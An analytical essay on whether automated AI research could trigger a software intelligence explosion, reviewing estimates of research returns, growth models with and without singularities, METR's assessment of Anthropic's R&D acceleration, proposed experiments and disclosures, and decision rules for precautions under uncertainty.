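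Measured progress can continue without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of transformer every year with more computing power. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's software becomes 63% more efficient each year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero. Two researchers studying the same models could report either rate, depending on which older model they used for comparison.

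With a fixed stock of chips, progress that comes only from larger training runs would stop, so Tadepalli includes the 2.6-fold gain, spread over 11 years, as one of his four rates. Used alone, this rate would put the efficiency returns at 0.10 and rule out a software intelligence explosion.

But that rate is probably too low, because it leaves out any contribution from the invention of the transformer. If a company had owned as many chips in 2012 as it did in 2023, replacing its LSTMs with modern transformers would have made its training about 3,360 times as efficient. At that fixed scale, efficiency grew at a rate of about 0.74 a year. Dividing by Tadepalli's 0.86 gives returns of about 0.86, not far below 1. At a much smaller scale, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold, the same calculation gives about 0.3. Both figures would be higher if research effort grew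 more slowly between 2012 and 2023 than it has since.

The comparison assumes that researchers would have discovered the same improvements with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an improvement may look modest in small experiments, so only developers with a lot of computing power notice its value. A company with a large fixed stock could test ideas at its current scale, but it couldn't learn which ones would help at ten times that scale.

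The experiments are also very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the trend for LSTMs has to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in computing power, so a small error in the slope would change the 352-fold figure a lot. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data or on improvements made after the main training run. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include too few suitable models at different scales to show whether gains depend on scale.

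Epoch AI considers both scale and better data important, and notes that AI capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily. The two explanations have different consequences for r. If most gains come from larger training runs, past estimates credit researchers with progress that a fixed stock of chips couldn't have supported. If most come from data, AI systems might be able to continue them by writing and checking training material for their successors. The Epoch AI article concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author thought before looking into the evidence, but that the limits on computing power aren't strong enough to rule one out.

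## Whether research follows one constant exponent

Every estimate of r so far assumes that research follows a power law, in which each doubling of research input or of A changes the pace of progress by the same factor, no matter how many doublings came before. The data behind this assumption cover only a few doublings of research input. Chip research doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, and US research as a whole doubled about four and a half times between the 1930s and the 2000s. An AI workforce could double twenty times in a few years, which is far outside the range of these data.

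*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains two equations that show what is at stake. The first is the usual power law, fitted to an economy in which research grows 4% a year and technology 1.25%. If AI then makes effective research grow fivefold every year for a decade, technology rises about 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. The second equation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find at all, but that growth rises only with the logarithm of research input:

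(growth rate of A) = θ × ln(R).

If the decade starts with a million researchers, the same surge in research now raises technology by about 22%, or 16 years of ordinary progress. The logarithmic version doesn't fit US history perfectly, since it implies that the 23-fold rise in research raised growth by about 30%, when in fact growth slowed. But the misfit is modest, and the equation's forecast is twenty times lower.

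### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord drops the power law and lets the speed of progress depend on A in any way at all:

(increase in A per unit of time) = f(A).

Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

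If f stays positive, A reaches infinity at t* when this integral is finite, and remains finite at every date when it is infinite. For a power law, f(A) = k × A^(1+ε), the integral is finite whenever ε is above zero. Under a power law, all growth faster than exponential therefore ends in a singularity, but this need not hold for other forms of f.

Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A × log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A × log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so there is no singularity. Log A grows exponentially, which makes A a double exponential, A₀^(e^t).

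The logarithmic equation above gives the same result. If AI systems do all the research and their number is k × A, the growth rate is θ × ln(k × A). Ord suggests a similar mechanism, in which each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work.

Growth without a singularity can be at least as fast as growth with one over any period that matters. The table compares the logarithmic equation, starting from 10,000 AI researchers, with a power law in which r is 1.05 and β is 1. In both cases software initially doubles every 4.5 months. The third column uses the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for how far software could improve.

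| | A after 26 months | A after 65 months | Time to improve by 16 factors of ten | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 150 | 70 million | 8.0 years | never |
| Power law, r = 1.05 | 87 | 1 million | 9.1 years | 11 years |

The path with no singularity would hit the ceiling first.

An economist might object that A × log A is even less likely than exact exponential growth, which is already a knife-edge case. Ord replies that this depends on which family of equations one considers. Considering only power laws rules out A × log A in advance, because it isn't a power law. In the family A × (log A)^q, growth is exponential if q is 0, faster than exponential but without a singularity if q is above 0 and up to and including 1, and ends in a singularity if q is above 1. Ord mentions a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, which would correspond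 to a q of one half if the pattern continued.

Ord concedes that the zone is still narrow, because duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of it. In the logarithmic equation, for example, any β above zero eventually makes the growth rate fall, since A^β outgrows log A. Ord says he would regard the possibility as something of a footnote if improvement were continuous, but his main argument is that improvement isn't continuous.

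### The time one round takes

An AI system that improves its successor has to find the improvement, test it and put it to use, often by training a new model. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time, which the smooth equations treat as zero.

If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there cannot be a singularity however large the improvements are. Li and colleagues found much the same for a fixed delay. Even f(A) = A², which produces a singularity in the smooth version, gives only double-exponential growth when rounds take equal time.

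Generation times could also shrink. For that case, Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without bound as the rounds go on. Without the first condition, only finitely many rounds are over by any date, and without the second, A stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. Both conditions are necessary, however fast A grows or generation times shrink, as these examples show.

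| Length of successive rounds, in years | Change in A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | doubles each round | singularity in year 4 |
| 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, … (2/n) | doubles each round | about 12,000 doublings by year 20, but never a singularity |
| 1/n^1.01 | rises by 1/n in round n | singularity in about year 101 |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | rises by 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | infinitely many rounds by year 4, but A rises by only 2 |

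The first row is a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on and so halve the time to the next doubling. The second and third rows show that whether a model has a singularity reveals little about how fast A grows. In the third, A has risen by only about 1,050 the day before it becomes infinite. The second has no singularity, yet A has more than 3,700 digits by year 20.

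A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will become infinite in a finite time. If each round takes a year and brings twice as many doublings as the last, the average doubling time shrinks towards zero, but only ten rounds have happened after ten years, so total growth is still finite.

Eth and Davidson point out in their Forethought report that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so developers might keep shortening generation times toward zero. Ord thinks a floor above zero is much more likely. Some rounds of improvement can already take only seconds, such as when an AI system redesigns the software it uses to call tools. But that software is a small part of what makes the system good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Developing a better method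 of pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

If rounds of research have a minimum length and each round improves A by a constant proportion, Ord expects growth to pass through several phases. It starts at the exponential pace of human research, speeds up while AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster exponential pace once they reach the minimum length, and then levels off near some limit.

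Progress could still be dangerously fast on that faster exponential, so Ord's theorem hardly weakens the case for such progress, though it considerably weakens the case for singularities. If each round doubled efficiency and took at least a month, software could become up to 4,096 times as efficient every year, compared with about six times at a doubling time of 4.5 months. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

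### A ceiling on parallel work

The power law also implies that enough researchers could in principle deliver any amount of progress in any amount of time, although with λ = 0.5, making progress a thousand times as fast takes a million times as many researchers. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

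He proposes that useful research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the "parallelization technology" that divides, coordinates and combines their work. In the notation used here, with P for the most research effort that current tools can absorb,

(growth rate of A) = θ × A^(−β) × min(R, P)^λ.

Suppose AI does all the research, so R is proportional to A, and each 1% improvement in software raises P by p percent. If p is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the workforce and the threshold for r is still 1. If p is lower, the ceiling eventually takes over, and growth accelerates only if

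p × r > 1.

With r = 1.2, β = 1 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 32 months if the ceiling never limits research. If the ceiling limits research from the start and p is 0.9, it comes after almost seven years. If p is 0.8, growth fades. With Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency returns, 1.07, p would have to exceed about 0.93 for a singularity to occur.

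In a smoother version of Trammell's idea, A determines how much research can usefully happen in parallel, and combines with R as computing power and labour did earlier:

(increase in A per unit of time) = θ × [½ × A^ρ + ½ × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

If ρ is −1, progress with unlimited researchers is only twice as fast as when R equals A. In that case, full automation raises growth to a higher constant rate.

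Existing data provide very little evidence about p. Trammell thinks that, historically, a lack of researchers usually held technology back more than difficulty in organising them, so past growth wouldn't show where the ceiling is. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen.

He gives two reasons why AI research would have a ceiling. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that each step of a training run needs the result of the step before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make a single run shorter. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some steps in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequences of decisions also can't be done efficiently in parallel. If so, extra copies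 of AI researchers can't save some of the time they spend thinking between experiments.

The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can learn from each other's results. AI systems have an advantage because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read every experiment log without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Identical copies also share the same biases, and he thinks quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and Niels Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, though he considers today's systems much less varied.

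### Exponents that change along the way

Even if research follows a power law at any given time, its exponents may change over time. Suppose β is 1, software starts out doubling every 4.5 months, and r is 1.3 for the first ten doublings and 0.7 from then on. After 19 months software is about 1,000 times as efficient and progress is eight times as fast as at the start. Anyone who fitted a constant r to that record would expect a singularity in less than three months. Instead progress slows, and after another 19 months it is back to its starting pace, with software a million times as efficient as at the start. If r were instead 0.7 for the first ten doublings and 1.3 from then on, a forecast based on an accurate estimate of r from the first ten doublings would miss the explosion.

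The exponent could drift in either direction. As a field matures, it uses up improvements that can be made only once. Tadepalli's two examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data collected on the web and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. New methods can make progress easier again, as neural networks did for Stockfish in 2020. Larger computers may have done the same for AI software, which is why Davidson lowers his estimate of r for a fixed stock of chips.

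The returns to capability could also change. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of AI technology shrinks the share of research that only people can do by the same proportion, and calls this assumption particularly important. If the last tasks are unusually hard to automate, the returns will fall as research nears full automation, which is when they matter most.

Ord argues that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves as A rises without limit, so slow progress over one range can be offset by faster progress over another. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He still counts measured acceleration as some evidence for one. This is reasonable, because exponents that have held for several doublings seem more likely to hold for the next two than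 for the next twenty.

In discrete-time models, growth can also cycle instead of fading or exploding. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy in which part of the stock of knowledge becomes obsolete each period. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises steeply enough with the stock, a burst of discovery makes the next ideas so hard to find that new knowledge no longer replaces what is lost. The stock then shrinks, discovery gets easier, and the cycle repeats.

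They describe their parameter values as a theoretical stress test, and real economies seem far from this case. If knowledge grows 1.5% a year and loses 5% a year to obsolescence, and capital and research spending stay on trend, cycles require a β of about 31, ten times the estimate for the US. In long periods of heavy obsolescence, cycles would require a much smaller β.

### More AI workers, or better ones

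Most of these models apply the power law to the number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run, which has a natural unit. But the intelligence explosion that people worry about is one in which AI systems get smarter, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* relies on an extra premise to connect the two. Explosive growth in the quality of algorithms implies at least explosive growth in the number of AI systems. It implies explosive growth in their intelligence only if intelligence keeps rising without bound as effective training compute rises.

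Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the same progress can be explosive on one scale and steady on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

Ord shows that the choice of measure matters less for singularities, the most extreme kind of growth. If A reaches infinity on some date, so does log A, and the same is true of any two measures that can only grow without bound together. Whether the growth rate keeps rising, a milder condition, depends heavily on the measure.

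One measure of progress can become infinite while others stay finite. A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks fails about once in 100, and one that succeeds on 99.9% fails about once in 1,000. If a system reaches 100% next March, its average time between failures becomes infinite then, even if nothing else remarkable happens. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or at original work. Infinite computing efficiency might also leave gaps in what systems can do, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

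The ceiling on parallel work may matter less if AI researchers become more able as well as more numerous. Trammell's ceiling limits how many researchers can work usefully at once, but he notes that AI systems could also develop better judgement about which research to pursue, and do so much faster than people. A researcher who picks the right experiment first needs fewer rounds of experiments, and adding any number of weaker researchers in parallel could not achieve this. Estimates of r based on the number of AI workers omit this gain from better judgement, so they could be too low even if the power law holds for the number of researchers.

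## What new measurements and experiments could show

AI systems now do enough AI research for the feedback loop to show up in the pace of progress, so in principle we could observe it directly instead of relying on records of human research. The most detailed attempt so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. But a doubled pace is compatible with an r above or below 1.

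### Why a speed-up is not enough

A one-time gain, such as AI making every researcher more productive overnight, can speed up progress. If research input then stopped growing, progress would slow again as research got harder.

A growing stock of chips can keep progress speeding up for longer. Suppose r is 0.8, people do all the research, and their number grows 2.3-fold a year. Software efficiency then doubles about once a year. Now suppose AI systems take over, running on a stock of chips that doubles every year. Research input grows with both efficiency and chips, so if g_C is the growth rate of the chips, the steady rate is

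g_A = r × (g_A + g_C), or g_A = r/(1 − r) × g_C.

With r at 0.8, progress would become about four times as fast and then stop accelerating, with efficiency doubling four times a year. This speedup would happen even though r stayed below 1.

While AI is taking over, growth can look explosive because a fast-growing part makes up a growing share of the whole. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share does, even if neither company speeds up. Adding fast-growing AI labour to slow-growing human labour has the same effect on research input.

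New methods can also change the trend. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capabilities for acceleration. On three of them, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several curves also fitted individual measures well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration. A switch to a better method could produce the faster improvement even if AI were not speeding up research.

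The sign to look for is a growth rate that keeps rising after we account for added chips and staff. From the idea production function, the growth rate of A itself changes at a proportional rate of

λ × g_R − β × g_A.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, this equals β × (r − 1) × g_A, which is positive only if r is above 1.

### How long the signal takes to appear

Under those conditions, when A rises by a factor F, the growth rate changes by a factor of F^(β(r−1)). The table assumes that β is 1 and that software initially doubles every 4.5 months.

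| r | Growth rate after a tenfold gain, relative to the start | Time taken | Growth rate after a thousandfold gain | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 19 months | 0.25 | 97 months |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 16 months | 0.71 | 54 months |
| 1.05 | 1.12 | 14 months | 1.41 | 38 months |
| 1.2 | 1.58 | 12 months | 3.98 | 24 months |

After a tenfold gain, growth is only 1.26 times as fast with an r of 1.05 as with an r of 0.95. After a thousandfold gain, it is twice as fast. If r is 1.2 rather than 0.8, growth is 2.5 times as fast after a tenfold gain and 16 times as fast after a thousandfold gain. A lower β makes these differences smaller. With the Stockfish value of 0.476, the factor of 1.26 falls to 1.12.

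METR's estimate for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold speed-up with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, gives a rough idea of how precisely researchers can measure such changes. With errors of that size, the growth rate would have to rise by about 37% before the change could be distinguished from chance. That rise would take about nine months if r is 1.2, nearly three years and a 500-fold improvement in software if r is 1.05, and more than 14 years if r is 1.01.

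In this model, the wait for a clear signal and the wait for the singularity are both inversely proportional to r − 1, so the signal always arrives about 27% of the way to the singularity. At r = 1.2, that would leave about two years between the signal and the singularity. The 27% figure is too optimistic for high values of r, because measuring a growth rate takes time. If r were 2, the singularity would come after six and a half months, before anyone had collected a year of data.

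In practice, the stock of chips grows, and correcting for that growth can introduce errors almost as large as the effect being measured. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's research computing grows 3.7-fold a year and that the exponent on that computing is between 0.59 and 0.75. With λ = 1, a year of added chips would by itself make progress 2.2 times as fast at the bottom of that range and 2.7 times as fast at the top. The two corrections differ by about 23%, almost as much as the 26% difference between an r of 1.05 and an r of 0.95 after a tenfold gain.

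The tests also have to remain useful for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. If models reach the top of a scale, measured progress slows even if the underlying technology is accelerating.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in model improvement, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is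 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

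These results are strong evidence that AI is speeding up research, but much weaker evidence about r. The 1.9 comes from comparing two periods, so it measures a single change of pace. Showing that growth keeps accelerating requires at least three. The index is also a statistical scale, and equal steps on it may not correspond to equal percentage gains in the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run.

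*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute would require software to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. To sustain that pace for a year, AI's help would have to keep growing, because faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner. Cotra's rough estimate for the current gain is tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

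An estimate of r depends on how much AI's boost to researchers' productivity grew over the year. Suppose software progress sped up 2.5-fold, from Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 a year to 2.3, and then stayed there. Dividing 2.3 by the growth rate of human staff alone, 0.86, gives an r of 2.7. If AI was already making researchers six times as productive at the start of the year and ten times by the end, research labour grew at about 1.4 and r is about 1.7. If the boost rose from twofold to tenfold, research labour grew at about 2.5 and r is only 0.93. The same benchmark scores are compatible with all three estimates, none of which allows for scarce experiments.

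Staff reports are weak evidence for choosing between them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because its sample was small, its questions and framing were coarse, and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

The evidence about chips is also disputed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back. But Davidson thinks shortages could still matter later, and considers the report only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, though much stronger evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon.

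Davidson's argument about chips depends on how much computing power for experiments grew, whereas METR's finding about compute concerns training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, because they would otherwise have more ideas than they could test. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, so AI's share falls from METR's 80% to 44%. Doubling software progress would then take a twofold gain in labour, compared with 3.5-fold if the chips for experiments were fixed.

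Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives. If the company couldn't easily get more chips or take them from other uses, the true share is closer to METR's figure. Until the company's actual allocation is public, the doubling can't show how fast research would go with a fixed amount of computing power.

METR saw more evidence than it could publish. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are among the figures most relevant to r. Releasing it might not settle the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's uncertain.

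### What OpenAI's task figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks many steps in the research process, including how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents, how staff spend their time, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on a capability index. Udinmwen (2026) reports the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

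These figures bear most directly on Tadepalli's capability condition, which depends on how fast the share of research that only people can do is shrinking. OpenAI's overall success rate was 23% in March and 46% in October, so the share of tasks that agents failed fell from 77% to 54%, a rate of about 0.6 a year. With this rate and his baseline values for everything else, Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of about 1.8. If software caused a little under half of the improvement, as he assumes for time horizons, the returns on a fixed stock of chips fall to about 0.8.

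This calculation shows how such data could be used, but it isn't a reliable estimate. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and they may hand over harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Tasks that take two to four hours are also only part of research. The gap between 79% and 25% matters too, because if research is limited by the tasks that agents do worst, the average success rate overstates how much automation has achieved.

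Measures of activity, such as the number of experiments run or the amount of code written, are even harder to interpret because they don't measure how much more efficient the resulting software is. A researcher who can run ten times as many experiments will probably include some that weren't worth running before, and agents may write more code than a person would to do the same job.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

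Observational data mix changes in labour, chips, data and methods. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments that change one of them at a time.

One proposal is to randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms. Random assignment would avoid a problem with ordinary company data, which is that the most promising projects tend to get the largest budgets.

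The number of teams such an experiment needs depends on how much their budgets differ. Suppose the logarithm of a team's progress has a standard deviation of 1, so that results commonly differ by a factor of three or more. If the exponent on computing power is two thirds, doubling the budget raises progress by about 59%, and a reliable test needs more than 70 teams in each group. If the budgets differ tenfold, about seven teams in each group are enough.

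Companies could also vary the amount of AI labour while holding computing power for experiments fixed, to help measure the elasticity of substitution between the two. If both inputs have equal weight, distinguishing an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 1 would take about 50 teams per group if one group had ten times as much labour as the other, but only a handful if it had a thousand times as much. A company could run the thousandfold test with AI agents, though not with human staff.

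These trials are hard to run well. Research can take months to produce useful results, and teams that share their discoveries make the groups harder to compare. Withholding AI from some participants also causes problems. METR found that its randomised trial of how much AI speeds up programmers became unreliable as developers opted out and began running several agents in parallel.

Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, small experiments are enough to make progress, and a fixed stock of chips limits researchers less. Gundlach and colleagues have done part of this work, but only with very small models. Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations can afford to test an idea at the scale of the best current models.

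Ho and Whitfill also want to separate the effects of data and algorithms. A simple experiment would train an old and a new algorithm on both old and new data, for four runs at each scale. If the new data produced most of the gain, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely. That conclusion would be weaker if AI systems had produced the new data, so the experiment would also need a record of how developers made that data.

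Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the dispute, partly because the growth model itself may be wrong. A trial with a thousand times as much AI labour could reveal a ceiling on parallel work today, but not how that ceiling would change as AI improves.

### The figures companies would have to publish

Tadepalli points out that AI developers each report different statistics and that no agreed measure of research automation exists. To estimate r and follow it over time, outsiders would need the same figures from each company every few months:

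- the computing power needed to train and run a model of fixed capability, measured at several scales
- the division of chips between training, experiments, AI researchers and customers
- the number of research staff, and the amount of useful research that AI systems add
- the share of research work that still needs a person, based on a fixed list of tasks
- the number of experiments, and their size relative to the company's largest models
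- the time from starting work on an improvement to using it in the next round of research
- the effort that goes into producing and selecting training data.

Efficiency would be the most valuable thing to measure, since it was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation. But measuring it would be of little use without figures for research effort.

Because r depends on growth rates, companies could publish most of these figures as indices, each set to 100 in the same starting month, without revealing their algorithms or the size of their budgets. But an index of algorithmic progress might reveal more than they are willing to share, given what Anthropic redacted. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that companies either publish the models behind their claims about acceleration or let third parties review them privately.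 Private review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't give other researchers the data to estimate r themselves.

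## Policy when growth may fall on either side of the threshold

Measurements may take years to show which side of the threshold AI software is on, and governments and AI companies have to decide on precautions before then. Some of those decisions don't depend on the answer.

In an invented example, an explosion would do 12 units of damage, while progress that fades would do none. A precaution costs 1 unit in either case and prevents all of the damage. On average, it is worth taking if the probability of an explosion is above 1/12, or about 8%. The three forecasters mentioned earlier put the chance that software is improving fast enough at 41%, 56% and 72%, so all three would take this precaution. If it cost 6 units, the break-even probability would be 50%, and the forecaster at 41% would decline it.

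We can also express the break-even point as a median estimate of r. In the table, we assume that estimates of r are as widely spread as Tadepalli's efficiency returns, and that an r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | Median r above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 75% | 1.35 |

A cheap precaution can therefore be worth taking even if r is probably below 1, but not under every published estimate. Ho and Whitfill estimate r at 0.32 for OpenAI after allowing for scarce experiments. With the same spread, the chance that r is above 1 is only about 0.5%, which is too low to justify the precaution. However, nobody knows whether their treatment of experiments is right. Someone who gave their estimate a weight of 85% and Tadepalli's 1.07 a weight of 15% would put the chance of an explosion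 at about 9%, which is high enough to justify it.

Research on r is worth more when precautions are expensive. At a 56% chance of an explosion, knowing for certain whether one would happen would save the cost of the precaution in the other 44% of cases. The average saving is 0.44 units if the precaution costs 1, and 2.64 units if it costs 6. If an explosion would do 24 units of damage instead of 12, the precaution costing 6 would be worth taking at any probability above 25%.

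### Rival rules for the same choice

Maximising the average outcome is only one way to decide. The table applies it and four other rules to the example.

| Rule | Precaution costing 1 | Precaution costing 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best estimate of r | take it if the estimate is above 1 | take it if the estimate is above 1 |
| Maximise expected value | take it above 8% | take it above 50% |
| Guard against the worst case | take it | take it |
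| Minimise the largest regret | take it | a tie |
| Do acceptably in every scenario (here, lose at most 3) | take it | neither choice is acceptable |

Acting on the best estimate is the simplest rule but the hardest to defend. A forecaster whose median is 0.9 would treat an explosion as impossible and refuse even the small precaution, although an explosion has a 41% chance under their own distribution. Their average loss would be 4.9 units instead of 1. A forecaster whose median is 1.07 would treat an explosion as certain and accept a loss of almost 12 units to prevent it.

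Expected value uses the whole distribution, but it requires probabilities that the data don't provide. Tadepalli's 49% is a share of simulated draws, not a probability, and Eth and Davidson's range of 30% to 60% spans the 50% break-even point. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of using expected value in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if they had assigned a probability to every outcome. His result is a reason to settle on some probability, but it doesn't determine which one a government should use. For the cheap precaution, a government only has to judge whether the chance is above 8%.

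Someone who guards against the worst case doesn't need probabilities. In the example, they would give up as much as 12 units even if the chance of an explosion were one in a million. Their choice therefore depends on the most extreme model, however implausible it is.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent set out a more moderate version in their 2008 book *Robustness*. A planner starts from a preferred model and guards only against models that are hard to distinguish from it with the available data. If the preferred model put the chance of an explosion at 41% and the alternatives put it as high as 45%, the planner would decline the precaution that costs 6. If the alternatives put it as high as 55%, the planner would take the precaution. This restriction would exclude far-fetched models but not an explosion in AI software, because existing data can't distinguish an r of 0.95 from an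 r of 1.05.

A planner who considers only the worst case may also choose to do nothing. Suppose we add a scenario in which AI progress fades and the precaution delays a medicine, causing a loss of 20 units. The worst outcome now comes from taking the precaution, so the planner would refuse it even if it were free.

Savage considered such rules too pessimistic. His 1951 article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* discussed minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances. Doing nothing before an explosion loses 12 units, when a precaution that uses 1 unit would have limited the loss to 1, so the regret is 11. Taking that precaution when progress fades has a regret of 1. If the precaution uses 6 units, both mistakes have a regret of 6.

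The economist Charles Manski, who recommends this rule for policy in *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013), points out that it often favours partial measures. If half of the precaution costs 3 units and prevents half of the damage, taking half reduces the largest regret from 6 to 3. Some safeguards can be divided like this, such as a requirement that covers only the largest developers, but a company that secures only half of its computers may still have its model stolen.

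Minimising the largest regret also has the odd property that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the precaution costs 5 units. Its largest regret is 5, against 7 for doing nothing, so a planner takes it. Now suppose the government could instead subsidise faster AI development, which would gain 3 units if progress fades and lose 20 in an explosion. The subsidy's largest regret is 15, so the planner rejects it. But if progress fades, the precaution is 8 units worse than the subsidy, so its largest regret rises to 8. The largest regret from doing nothing is still 7, so the planner drops the precaution.

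In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND instead use computers to test each plan in many scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it does acceptably in most of them. The choice of scenarios and the standard for acceptable results are both judgements. In the example, with a limit of 3 units, doing nothing fails if there is an explosion, and the precaution costing 6 fails in every scenario. Lempert and colleagues would respond by designing a third plan, such as one that starts with low-cost measures and becomes stricter if evidence of an explosion appears.

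### Measures that are useful on both sides

Most of the policy proposals in Eth and Davidson's Forethought report are modest first steps of this kind. Under these proposals, AI companies would continuously measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties. They would also test whether a new system can do AI research, both before training it and before deploying it. In these tests, they would give the system the best available tools to avoid underestimating it. Companies would also track how much existing AI tools help their own staff.

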